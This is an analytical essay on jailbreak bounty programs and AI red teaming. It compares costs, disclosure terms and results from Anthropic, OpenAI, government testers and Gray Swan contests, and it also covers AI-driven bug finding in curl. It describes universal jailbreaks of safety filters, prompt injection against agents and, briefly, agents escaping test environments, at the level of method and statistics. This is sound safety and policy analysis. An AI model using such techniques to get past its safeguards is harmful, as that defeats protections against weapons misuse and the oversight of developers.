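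A fixed question set helps here too, because specialists can write the marking scheme once. An automated grader could then reject the clearest failures and leave specialists only the promising reports. If it rejected 18 of the 19 invalid reports, the cost of specialist grading would fall to about $5,000 per valid jailbreak. The developer would have to check that the automated grader wasn't rejecting valid jailbreaks.

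Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise a different problem: developers grade their own weaknesses against rubrics that researchers can't see. A developer that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose public rubrics and appeals to an independent expert. Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so they know the process well but aren't neutral about it. Researchers who report software bugs also dispute severity, but they can usually support their claims with a demonstration that anyone can run.

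### Where the fix reaches

The premise that a flaw can be bought and fixed holds better for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers than for most software. When Google ships a Chrome fix, machines stay exposed until people install it. A developer that changes a filter on its servers protects every user at once, and attackers have no old copies to study.

A developer can even switch off a hosted model for every customer in an evening, which no browser vendor could do with its product. The export order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on June 12, and the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*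 (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Users can also remove the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, notes that people who handle reports must now account for these uncontrolled modified copies. It cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was only about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A jailbreak report can help the developer train its next model but does almost nothing for the copies already in circulation, so testing before release is more important.

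Jailbreaks can also work on models from several companies, so *Policy Pulse* treats universal jailbreaks as a problem for developers to coordinate on rather than solve alone. A developer that fixes such a jailbreak after receiving a report protects only its own users. Users of other companies' models remain exposed, like those whose computers lack a software update, until somebody tells those companies.

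### What a report can give away

Software vendors usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, then let the finder publish. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that has handled such reports since 1988, contacts every affected vendor and sets a publication date. The details are mostly harmless once everyone has the fix.

A jailbreak report can stay dangerous for longer than a software bug report. It may contain the model's harmful answers, which are just as useful to an attacker after the developer fixes the jailbreak. The method may also work on another company's model, or an attacker may be able to adapt it to get past the new filter.

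AI developers have responded with strict non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's biological bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, replies, findings and communications. They say it isn't clear that a participant in either program may warn another developer about a jailbreak that also affects that developer's models.

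Secrecy also reduces what a developer gets for its money. Many software researchers work partly for public credit, which in Gal-Or and colleagues' model lets a vendor offer a smaller bounty. A researcher who can never describe the work gets no credit for it, and may want more money or stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one forum user who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought signing an agreement was "a lot to ask". One user's comment is weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many people who find jailbreaks simply publish them on X.

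One proposal is for agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers secret but allow a general description once the developer has fixed the problem, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected companies. Looser terms are possible. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic. However, the program pays nothing, and cyber may be an easier case than biology because defenders can fix a software vulnerability once they know about it.

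Refusing reports is no safer, since the jailbreak remains and the person who found it has nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. A channel also needs someone to read the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

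### The comparison by the NCSC and AISI

In a September 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared software vulnerabilities with ways past AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they started from the NCSC's guidance on software vulnerabilities and drew on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They considered both paid bounties for finding ways past safeguards and disclosure programs for reporting them.

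They broadly welcomed the approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought such programs could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer, and that triage could be a significant burden.

Their advice addresses several of the five premises. They say a program should define its scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. A fixed question set provides that definition. They also say reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for sharing them. A stored copy of the conversation would let a triager see the original answer even if the model refuses the next time.

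The NCSC and AISI also left open how developers should repair reported weaknesses, what incentives participants need and how companies could cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. Another open question was how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. The software score has a similar problem, since a flaw can matter far more in a hospital than on a hobbyist's website.

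Anthropic's draft scale rates severity, but only for cyber jailbreaks. In 2026, CNAS proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and meet developers every month. In July of that year, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, which could help when several companies share a weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the tool as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

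The NCSC and AISI advise developers to have mature security and disclosure processes, carry out their own review and deal with the weaknesses they find before opening a bounty program. This is their most useful advice for an AI developer's budget, because a developer that opens a program too early pays outsiders for jailbreaks its own testers would soon have found, and pays specialists to grade every report. The case for waiting is stronger for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because one weakness can produce hundreds of working variants and each report may cost thousands of dollars to check.

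## What AI developers' bounties and red teams have found

Anthropic and OpenAI both run ongoing private bounties for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has also published results from several rounds of testing, so readers can compare what bounty hunters, government testers and automated tests found in similar safeguards.

### What the programs pay for

Anthropic already had a private bounty for safety problems in its released models when it began paying for jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. OpenAI started with released products. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) did the same for GPT-5.

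OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions and listed only the single-prompt prize, though OpenAI could give smaller awards at its discretion. It covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the bounty an ongoing program.

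| Program | Scope | Timing | Who can take part | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including weapons and cybersecurity | Before release | Invited researchers | Up to $15,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, weapons | Before release | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 | Not stated in the announcement |
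| Anthropic, continuing | Universal jailbreaks, biology | After release, with occasional tests of unreleased filters | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Agreement covers jailbreaks even after a fix |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreaks, biology | April 23 to July 27, 2026 | Vetted applicants | $25,000, later $50,000 | Agreement covers all findings |
| OpenAI, continuing | Universal jailbreaks, biology, from GPT-5.6 onwards | After release | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
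| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | After release | Anyone | From $250 | Not stated in the announcement |

Under its original GPT-5.5 terms, OpenAI offered $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. That limited its bill, but once somebody had won, everyone else had much less reason to keep looking. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, and the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the elicited answers are. It can learn about several weaknesses this way but can't know the cost in advance.

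Under its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. These criteria are close to the distinction it drew in 2023 between jailbreaks and ordinary bugs.

Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, such as one that makes an assistant leak a user's private emails, but nothing for jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, describes Meta's bounty as limited to privacy and security issues and lists no program at xAI.

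### The private bounty of 2024

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the results of a bounty, almost certainly the one Anthropic announced in August 2024. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Only 183 became active, meaning that they made at least 15 requests and the filters blocked at least three of them.

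Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine contained them for more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail that a model without safeguards would give, no report contained qualifying answers to more than five.

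Anthropic paid $95,000 in a bounty that found no universal jailbreak, because partial jailbreaks earned part of the reward. That is nearly half the cost of a $200,000 tester.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the search, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, adjusted it using surveys, and warn that participants may have overstated their hours. Almost $3,000 of the $95,000 went to survey responses. The rest comes to about $20 per hour of searching, whereas an employee who costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $75 an hour.

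Some of that money paid for findings that were less valuable than they seemed. In the most serious reports, participants had mostly found ways to score well with Anthropic's automated grader, and Sharma and colleagues believe many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in how it had installed the filters. Ordinary software testing before the bounty opened might have caught that mistake.

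The choice of questions also mattered. Only four reports unlocked the hardest question, but more than 30 unlocked the easiest. If Anthropic had set only easy questions, it might well have recorded a universal jailbreak against the same filters.

The larger problem is that these filters would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The bounty showed that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of attacks, but a developer has to release a much more permissive one because hardly anyone would use a chatbot that refused so often.

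### A week open to everyone

Anthropic then built filters that raised the model's refusal rate on traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. Sharma and colleagues found no single technique in these tests that got the model to answer all ten of their chemical weapons questions, and took this as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

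For a week from February 3, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a system of this kind in a challenge with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
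|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one level, of 13,960 |
| **Estimated hours** | 4,720 | 3,700, or over 10,000 with everyone included |
| **Attempts** | 113 reports | Over 300,000 chats, or over 800,000 with everyone included |
| **Questions** | 10 | 8 |
| **Universal jailbreaks** | None | One, and another on the borderline |
| **Money paid** | $95,000 | $55,000 |

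The selected researchers faced much stricter filters than the public did, and for most of the program they could resubmit a report only once. Members of the public could check their answers with an automated grader as they went. These differences make it hard to conclude that the crowd found what the researchers had missed.

The difference could also be luck. If the private bounty had produced universal jailbreaks at the same rate as the public challenge, one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would have been:

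e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28%

The comparison with Anthropic's automated tests is more informative because the safeguards were probably very similar. The public found a universal jailbreak within a week, after the automated tests had found none. A developer that relied on automated testing alone would have been too confident in these filters.

Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and it later added prizes for the other two successful entrants. All four successes came after the announcement, but four are too few to show whether the money attracted better people or persuaded them to work harder, or whether the successful entrants simply needed most of a week.

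In Anthropic's challenge, 2.4% of participants passed at least one level. Specialists couldn't have read all 800,000 chats, so a contest of this size depends on automated grading. Anthropic's grader sometimes refused to grade an answer, and Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

### Four versions of a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence, because bounty hunters attacked four versions of Anthropic's filters under broadly similar rules. The highest reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

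| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find, as reported by hunters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
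| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The hunters found universal jailbreaks in the two earlier versions, so a lack of skill can't fully explain why they found none in the later ones. Anthropic had also made the search easier by giving participants old questions with their marking schemes, and had increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks while reducing those for narrower ones. These changes make the later results more impressive, unless the four new questions Anthropic introduced were harder.

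The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, and hunters found no universal jailbreaks in it. But they made only 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 695,000 on the oldest version, where they found four universal jailbreaks. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of producing none. Finding none is therefore only weak evidence that the final version is harder to break.

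The same calculation for the third version gives only a 4% chance of finding none. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on that version, for rewards of up to $35,000, without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A developer relying on the bounty would have concluded that this version was safe from universal jailbreaks. The bounty results were still useful because they suggested that most hunters couldn't break the filters. But a state or a well-funded criminal group could probably hire people more like the experts.

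### The price of a universal jailbreak

Hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 114 attempts an hour. If they worked at the same pace on the oldest version, they spent about 6,100 hours on it, or roughly 1,500 for each universal jailbreak. The successful hunters reported an average of 27 hours, so people who found nothing presumably spent most of the total.

At $100 an hour, 1,500 hours of staff time would cost $150,000, several times the highest reward. Like Chrome's bounty, this one looks cheap because hunters aren't paid for searches that fail. However, a developer could hire a successful hunter, who might need far fewer than 1,500 hours to find the next jailbreak.

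Cunningham and colleagues also describe how Anthropic used test findings to redesign its filters. Further testing of the oldest version had exposed two broad types of weakness, and the redesign addressed both. The new design at first needed 50% more computing power, but the final version needed only 3.5% as much as the oldest. It also refused slightly less traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.073%. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's filters in June 2026, it had to accept more refusals of harmless requests. Given more time, a redesign seems able to avoid that increase.

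Some of the jailbreaks were less dangerous than they appeared, because they made the model worse at reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get unreliable help, although the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that harms the model's abilities less.

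Sharma and colleagues found a software mistake that looked like a universal jailbreak, and Cunningham and colleagues report that such mistakes can create effective universal jailbreaks. Staff can look for these mistakes before release with methods that software companies already use, so paying outsiders up to $35,000 to find them would be wasteful.

### Staff, governments and outsiders

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran targeted red teaming on cybersecurity and biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The partners were trying the model on real work, so their number is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone had attacked the safeguards.

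AISI's testers then developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 biology bounty on the day it published the system card, so attackers could have been looking for the same weaknesses as the bounty hunters from the start.

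Six hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that successful hunters reported for Anthropic's filters, but the two figures come from different companies' safeguards and different kinds of request. AISI's staff also do this work professionally. Government testers of earlier Anthropic models had access to early versions of the safeguards and to classifier data, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Bounty hunters don't normally get that much access.

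The access seems to have been worthwhile for Anthropic. Testers from AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, and Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker could do something similar with a partial jailbreak, so developers have good reason to pay for partial results even when they seem harmless.

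Outsiders can still find flaws in a model that the government has tested. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI considered them extremely strong.

eWeek reports that AISI didn't get to test Anthropic's latest model before release. AISI can still test it afterwards, but Anthropic has lost the chance to fix whatever AISI finds before users and attackers get the model. For a developer, this kind of testing resembles internal testing more than a bounty, even though the testers work for a government.

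OpenAI also found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards through its own automated red teaming, and improved its filters' coverage of them for GPT-5.6. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI focused more on training the model itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the tests, and the refusal rate on known attacks doesn't measure how many hours a skilled person would need to invent a new one.

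OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its safety overview of Astra. Software companies do the same with old bugs, to check that a change hasn't brought them back. A jailbreak report can therefore be useful for several later models, which partly offsets how quickly its severity can fall.

### Hours that mean different things

Each group of testers measures effort differently. Sharma and colleagues estimated the combined hours of everyone who took part, successful or not. Cunningham and colleagues give a time for each jailbreak that comes from the people who found it and leaves out everyone who failed. AISI's testers took six hours to develop one jailbreak, starting with whatever they had learned from other models.

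If a hundred people each spend 30 hours attacking a filter and one succeeds, a developer could report this as 30 hours per jailbreak or as 3,000. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to how long a skilled attacker might take, while the 3,000-hour figure is closer to the hours a developer would have to pay for if it hired all hundred people without knowing in advance who would succeed.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Because the same testers used the same measure, this is better evidence of progress than a comparison between one company's bounty and another company's red team. The finding applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, and safeguards vary a lot between models.

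A lack of findings is harder to interpret when the reward is low. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours of work, a guaranteed $25,000 reward comes to $250 an hour. A hunter with a one-in-ten chance of success can expect only $25 an hour, and might reasonably do something else. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with larger incentives, partly because they earned the reward as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's.

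OpenAI raised its reward to $50,000, perhaps because too few people were taking part, because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it now values them more. Participants in its biology bounties must keep their findings secret, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to say how many universal jailbreaks it has paid for.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public red-teaming contests since September 2024. Contestants in the first one jailbroke models from every developer, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Some open models from Chinese companies lasted only minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day.

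Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on October 20, 2026, with its largest competition so far, which offers $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring the competition. Contestants attack AI agents through prompt injection, and Gray Swan releases new scenarios each week until November 2.

If the four sponsors of the shared contest divided the prizes equally, each would pay $75,000, which is less than Anthropic paid in its private bounty. They could all learn from attacks that work on several companies' models, and they don't have to recruit participants or build test environments themselves. But a sponsor can't direct everyone's attention to its own newest safeguard.

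Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. Some of these contests involve models without safeguards, which Gray Swan doesn't offer on the public site. It first attacks its own test environments to see whether an agent could escape.

The chat channel for the public contests' community grew to about 15,000 members. That number hasn't fallen, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models. Attacking an agent requires more technical knowledge than persuading a chatbot to say something forbidden. Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people involved.

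Fredrikson has a commercial interest in saying that good testers are scarce, since his company supplies them. But if he is right, developers are competing for a small group, and another $100,000 in rewards may mostly mean paying the same testers more. The new Arena includes beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan invites the best performers to work on its tests for clients. A developer might get more new testers by supporting such training than by raising its top reward again.

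### Short programs and closed doors

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the developers' bounties as too narrow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered one model in one product for about three months, and applicants needed relevant experience. According to the post, Anthropic's May 2025 program was open for only about a week.

The results support the complaint about short programs. In the public challenge, nobody cleared every level until the sixth day. One universal jailbreak reported by Cunningham and colleagues took 100 hours, or ten weeks for someone working ten hours a week. A one-week bounty would miss most jailbreaks of that kind. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted continuing programs, so they may have reached the same conclusion.

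The developers' reasons for restricting who takes part are stronger. Anthropic said in 2024 that starting with invited researchers would let it refine its processes and give timely feedback, and it planned to open the program more widely later. Free access to a model also attracts people who want to use it for purposes other than red teaming. For the bounties on the last two versions of its filters, Anthropic replaced general credits with access to a special version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. It also did not count anyone whose requests the filters refused 5% of the time or less, since those people might not have been red teaming.

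A permanent public bounty could also help attackers. Anthropic points out that the automated grader in its public challenge told people whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone planning real harm would have to follow the instructions to find out. The forum post suggests grading with AI models to make public submissions affordable. Automated grading worked for a week in 2025, but an open program that graded answers about biological weapons every day might let attackers check their instructions without having to try them.

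Requiring experience may also keep out some of the best testers. The top jailbreaker on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The post proposes letting applicants without credentials show their ability in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, and then join a private bounty. This seems better than opening the program to everyone or choosing people by their CVs. Anthropic has already taken a step in this direction by including motivated newcomers in its 2024 bounty.

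The post also objects to the 50% reproducibility rule in OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, because an attack that works only once can still do serious damage. To limit the cost of checking reports, OpenAI could accept less reliable attacks only where the possible harm is large.

At the time of the post, OpenAI's public program had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was the $250 minimum. The post dates the program from July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover anywhere from a few months to most of a year. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but says that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may be minimising what counts. The post recommends that OpenAI publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, which could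 help outsiders decide between these explanations.

The post also recommends that AI companies study whether their bounties help at all, and says the effect may be negligible. Anthropic's tests on four versions of its filters come closest to such a study. OpenAI had a chance to do something similar in July 2026, when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were both in its biology bounty for 18 days at the same reward.

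## How automated bug finding changes the cost of both

AI tools have made it cheaper for staff, bounty hunters and attackers to search for flaws. They have also made it easy to write a long, convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. A vendor gains from cheaper searches only if its staff can keep up with the false reports, so it helps to separate the cost of finding a flaw from the costs of checking and fixing it.

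### Finding, checking and fixing

For each flaw that a vendor repairs, the cost is roughly:

finding + (checking one report / share of reports that are valid) + fixing

A developer pays for finding bugs through rewards in a bounty program and through salaries and computing in an internal search. The internal equivalent of a bounty report is anything the staff or their tools flag.

Suppose a vendor spends $8,000 to find each real flaw and $3,000 to fix it. Checking a report costs $150 and 15% of reports are valid, which adds $1,000 per real flaw. At $12,000 per flaw, $120,000 pays for ten repaired flaws. If AI cuts the cost of finding by 90%, the total falls to $4,800 per flaw and the same budget pays for 25. The number of repaired flaws rises only two and a half times because checking and fixing cost the same as before, and the vendor's engineers have 15 more repairs to make.

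If the AI tools also reduce the valid share from 15% to 5%, checking costs $3,000 per flaw and the total is $6,800. That is still less than $12,000, but a bounty that had cost $1,000 per reward would become much more expensive.

### Why curl stopped paying

Something like this happened to curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty opened in April 2019 and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. That is about $1,150 per vulnerability, almost exactly what Chrome's bounty had cost per vulnerability a decade earlier.

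Slightly more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people, usually for at least half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. If a report took an average of 3.5 person-hours, the team spent about 23 hours on reports for each real vulnerability at the old rate and 70 at the new one. At $75 an hour, the cost per real vulnerability rose from $1,750 to $5,250, the latter being more than four times the average reward.

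The real increase was probably larger, because bad reports used to be easy to dismiss. In an earlier post, Stenberg said that most took only a few minutes, and that long, well-written ones were the problem. AI made those easy to produce. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid the rewards for years, so the main burden was the time that curl's seven security team members spent on reports. Some of them had perhaps three hours a week for the project.

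Stenberg first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Banned users could open new accounts. He rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee might keep out people with real findings. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026.

curl wasn't typical. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly.

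### More reports, and better ones

Reports fell at first, though some of the AI-written junk continued, as Stenberg noted in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports then doubled and the share confirmed recovered to about 15 or 16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

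The reports curl receives seem to have improved because the tools changed, not because its bounty ended. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People working on Firefox reported the same trend, even though Mozilla still pays for flaws.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Twice as many reports with three times the confirmed share means about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Each needs a patch, a history of when the bug appeared and a public advisory, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them. Better reports had reduced the work of checking per real flaw, but the total workload had grown.

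The number of confirmed flaws also overstates the benefit. All those found in the previous few years had been low or medium severity, and Stenberg has since complained about AI models that combine curl's options in ways no real application would. Finding such a flaw can have little value even when the flaw is valid.

curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. Since October 26 it has asked people to report low and medium-severity flaws in public, as Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, describes. He hopes that more people will share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws. The policy moves some of the cost from curl's team to its users.

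curl now gets more valid reports without rewards than it did with them. When AI makes searching cheap enough, some people will evidently do it for credit or to promote their tools. A developer with a less famous product shouldn't count on the same attention.

### AI searches by vendors

Software projects can run the same tools themselves. By May 2026, eight to ten months of AI scans had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Three later searches show how much checking the results can need.

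| Search of curl in 2026 | Findings | Vulnerabilities curl confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Mythos model | 5 reported as confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 |
| A week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, with OpenAI | 22 | 1 by mid-June |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The Trail of Bits figures are from Stenberg's email of June 12. The OSS-Scanner figures are from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), which counts another 36 of the findings as ordinary bugs. One finding was wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

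The Mythos scan of curl in May found no memory-safety flaws. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported one that was among the worst in curl for a long time. Unless a change made after May introduced it, the first scan missed it. A clean result from one AI tool is therefore weak evidence that the next tool won't find flaws.

OpenAI has searched its own products in a similar way. According to its *Codex Security now in research preview*, its scanner found a critical flaw in authentication between customers' accounts, along with many other problems that staff patched within hours. The company has since built what it calls a Defense Factory, in which AI agents look for flaws, try to reproduce them in isolated copies of its systems and draft repairs for people to review.

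The Defense Factory grew out of a security sprint involving more than 250 people. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that participants closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, although some may have come from an existing backlog. The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. OpenAI could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on a running system, but after that step the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Internal AI search therefore produces duplicates and doubtful reports, as a bounty does, but machines can do much of the checking if the developer builds an environment to run the tests.

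That still takes a lot of labour. If 250 people earning $150,000 a year had worked on the sprint full-time for a week, their time would have cost about $720,000.

The financial technology company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the AI's patches, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*. OpenAI sells the models involved and chose the playbook's examples, so the results probably aren't typical.

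Finding bugs in open-source software has outpaced fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Trail of Bits identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches in a project covering 19 programs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI has a human engineer check every finding before it reaches the software's maintainers. This spares maintainers some of the work that overwhelmed the curl project, but they still have to accept the patches.

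### Charging outsiders to take part

Bounty platforms have mostly responded by making it harder to submit a report. In March 2026, after its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who mass-submit low-effort reports. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a reward, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. GitHub requires a working demonstration from everyone.

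Oyama and colleagues call the burden of such rules "friction", which can take the form of money, time or the loss of anonymity. It falls on researchers but not on attackers, who never submit reports. It can also deter people who have found real problems. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and had its reports closed without payment because reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

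The model starts from Gal-Or and colleagues' race between ethical hackers and attackers and adds two things. Researchers join only if their expected gain covers the friction, so more friction means fewer researchers. The vendor also pays to process reports, at a rate β for each unit of the researchers' combined effort:

vendor's cost = expected breach losses + expected rewards + β × total search effort

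With ten attackers and a fixed reward, Oyama and colleagues then raise the friction enough to cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. The units are arbitrary.

| Triage burden, β | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction | Change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

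With fewer researchers competing, attackers win more often. The resulting loss is the same in every row, while the saving on triage grows with β. The two are equal when β is about 0.21, so anti-spam rules lower the vendor's profit when β is below that and raise it when β is above.

The more a vendor has to lose from a breach, the larger its triage burden must be before it benefits from the rules. A platform might not notice the harm, because each remaining researcher wins more often (2.3% of the time instead of 1.7%), which improves its statistics on individual success.

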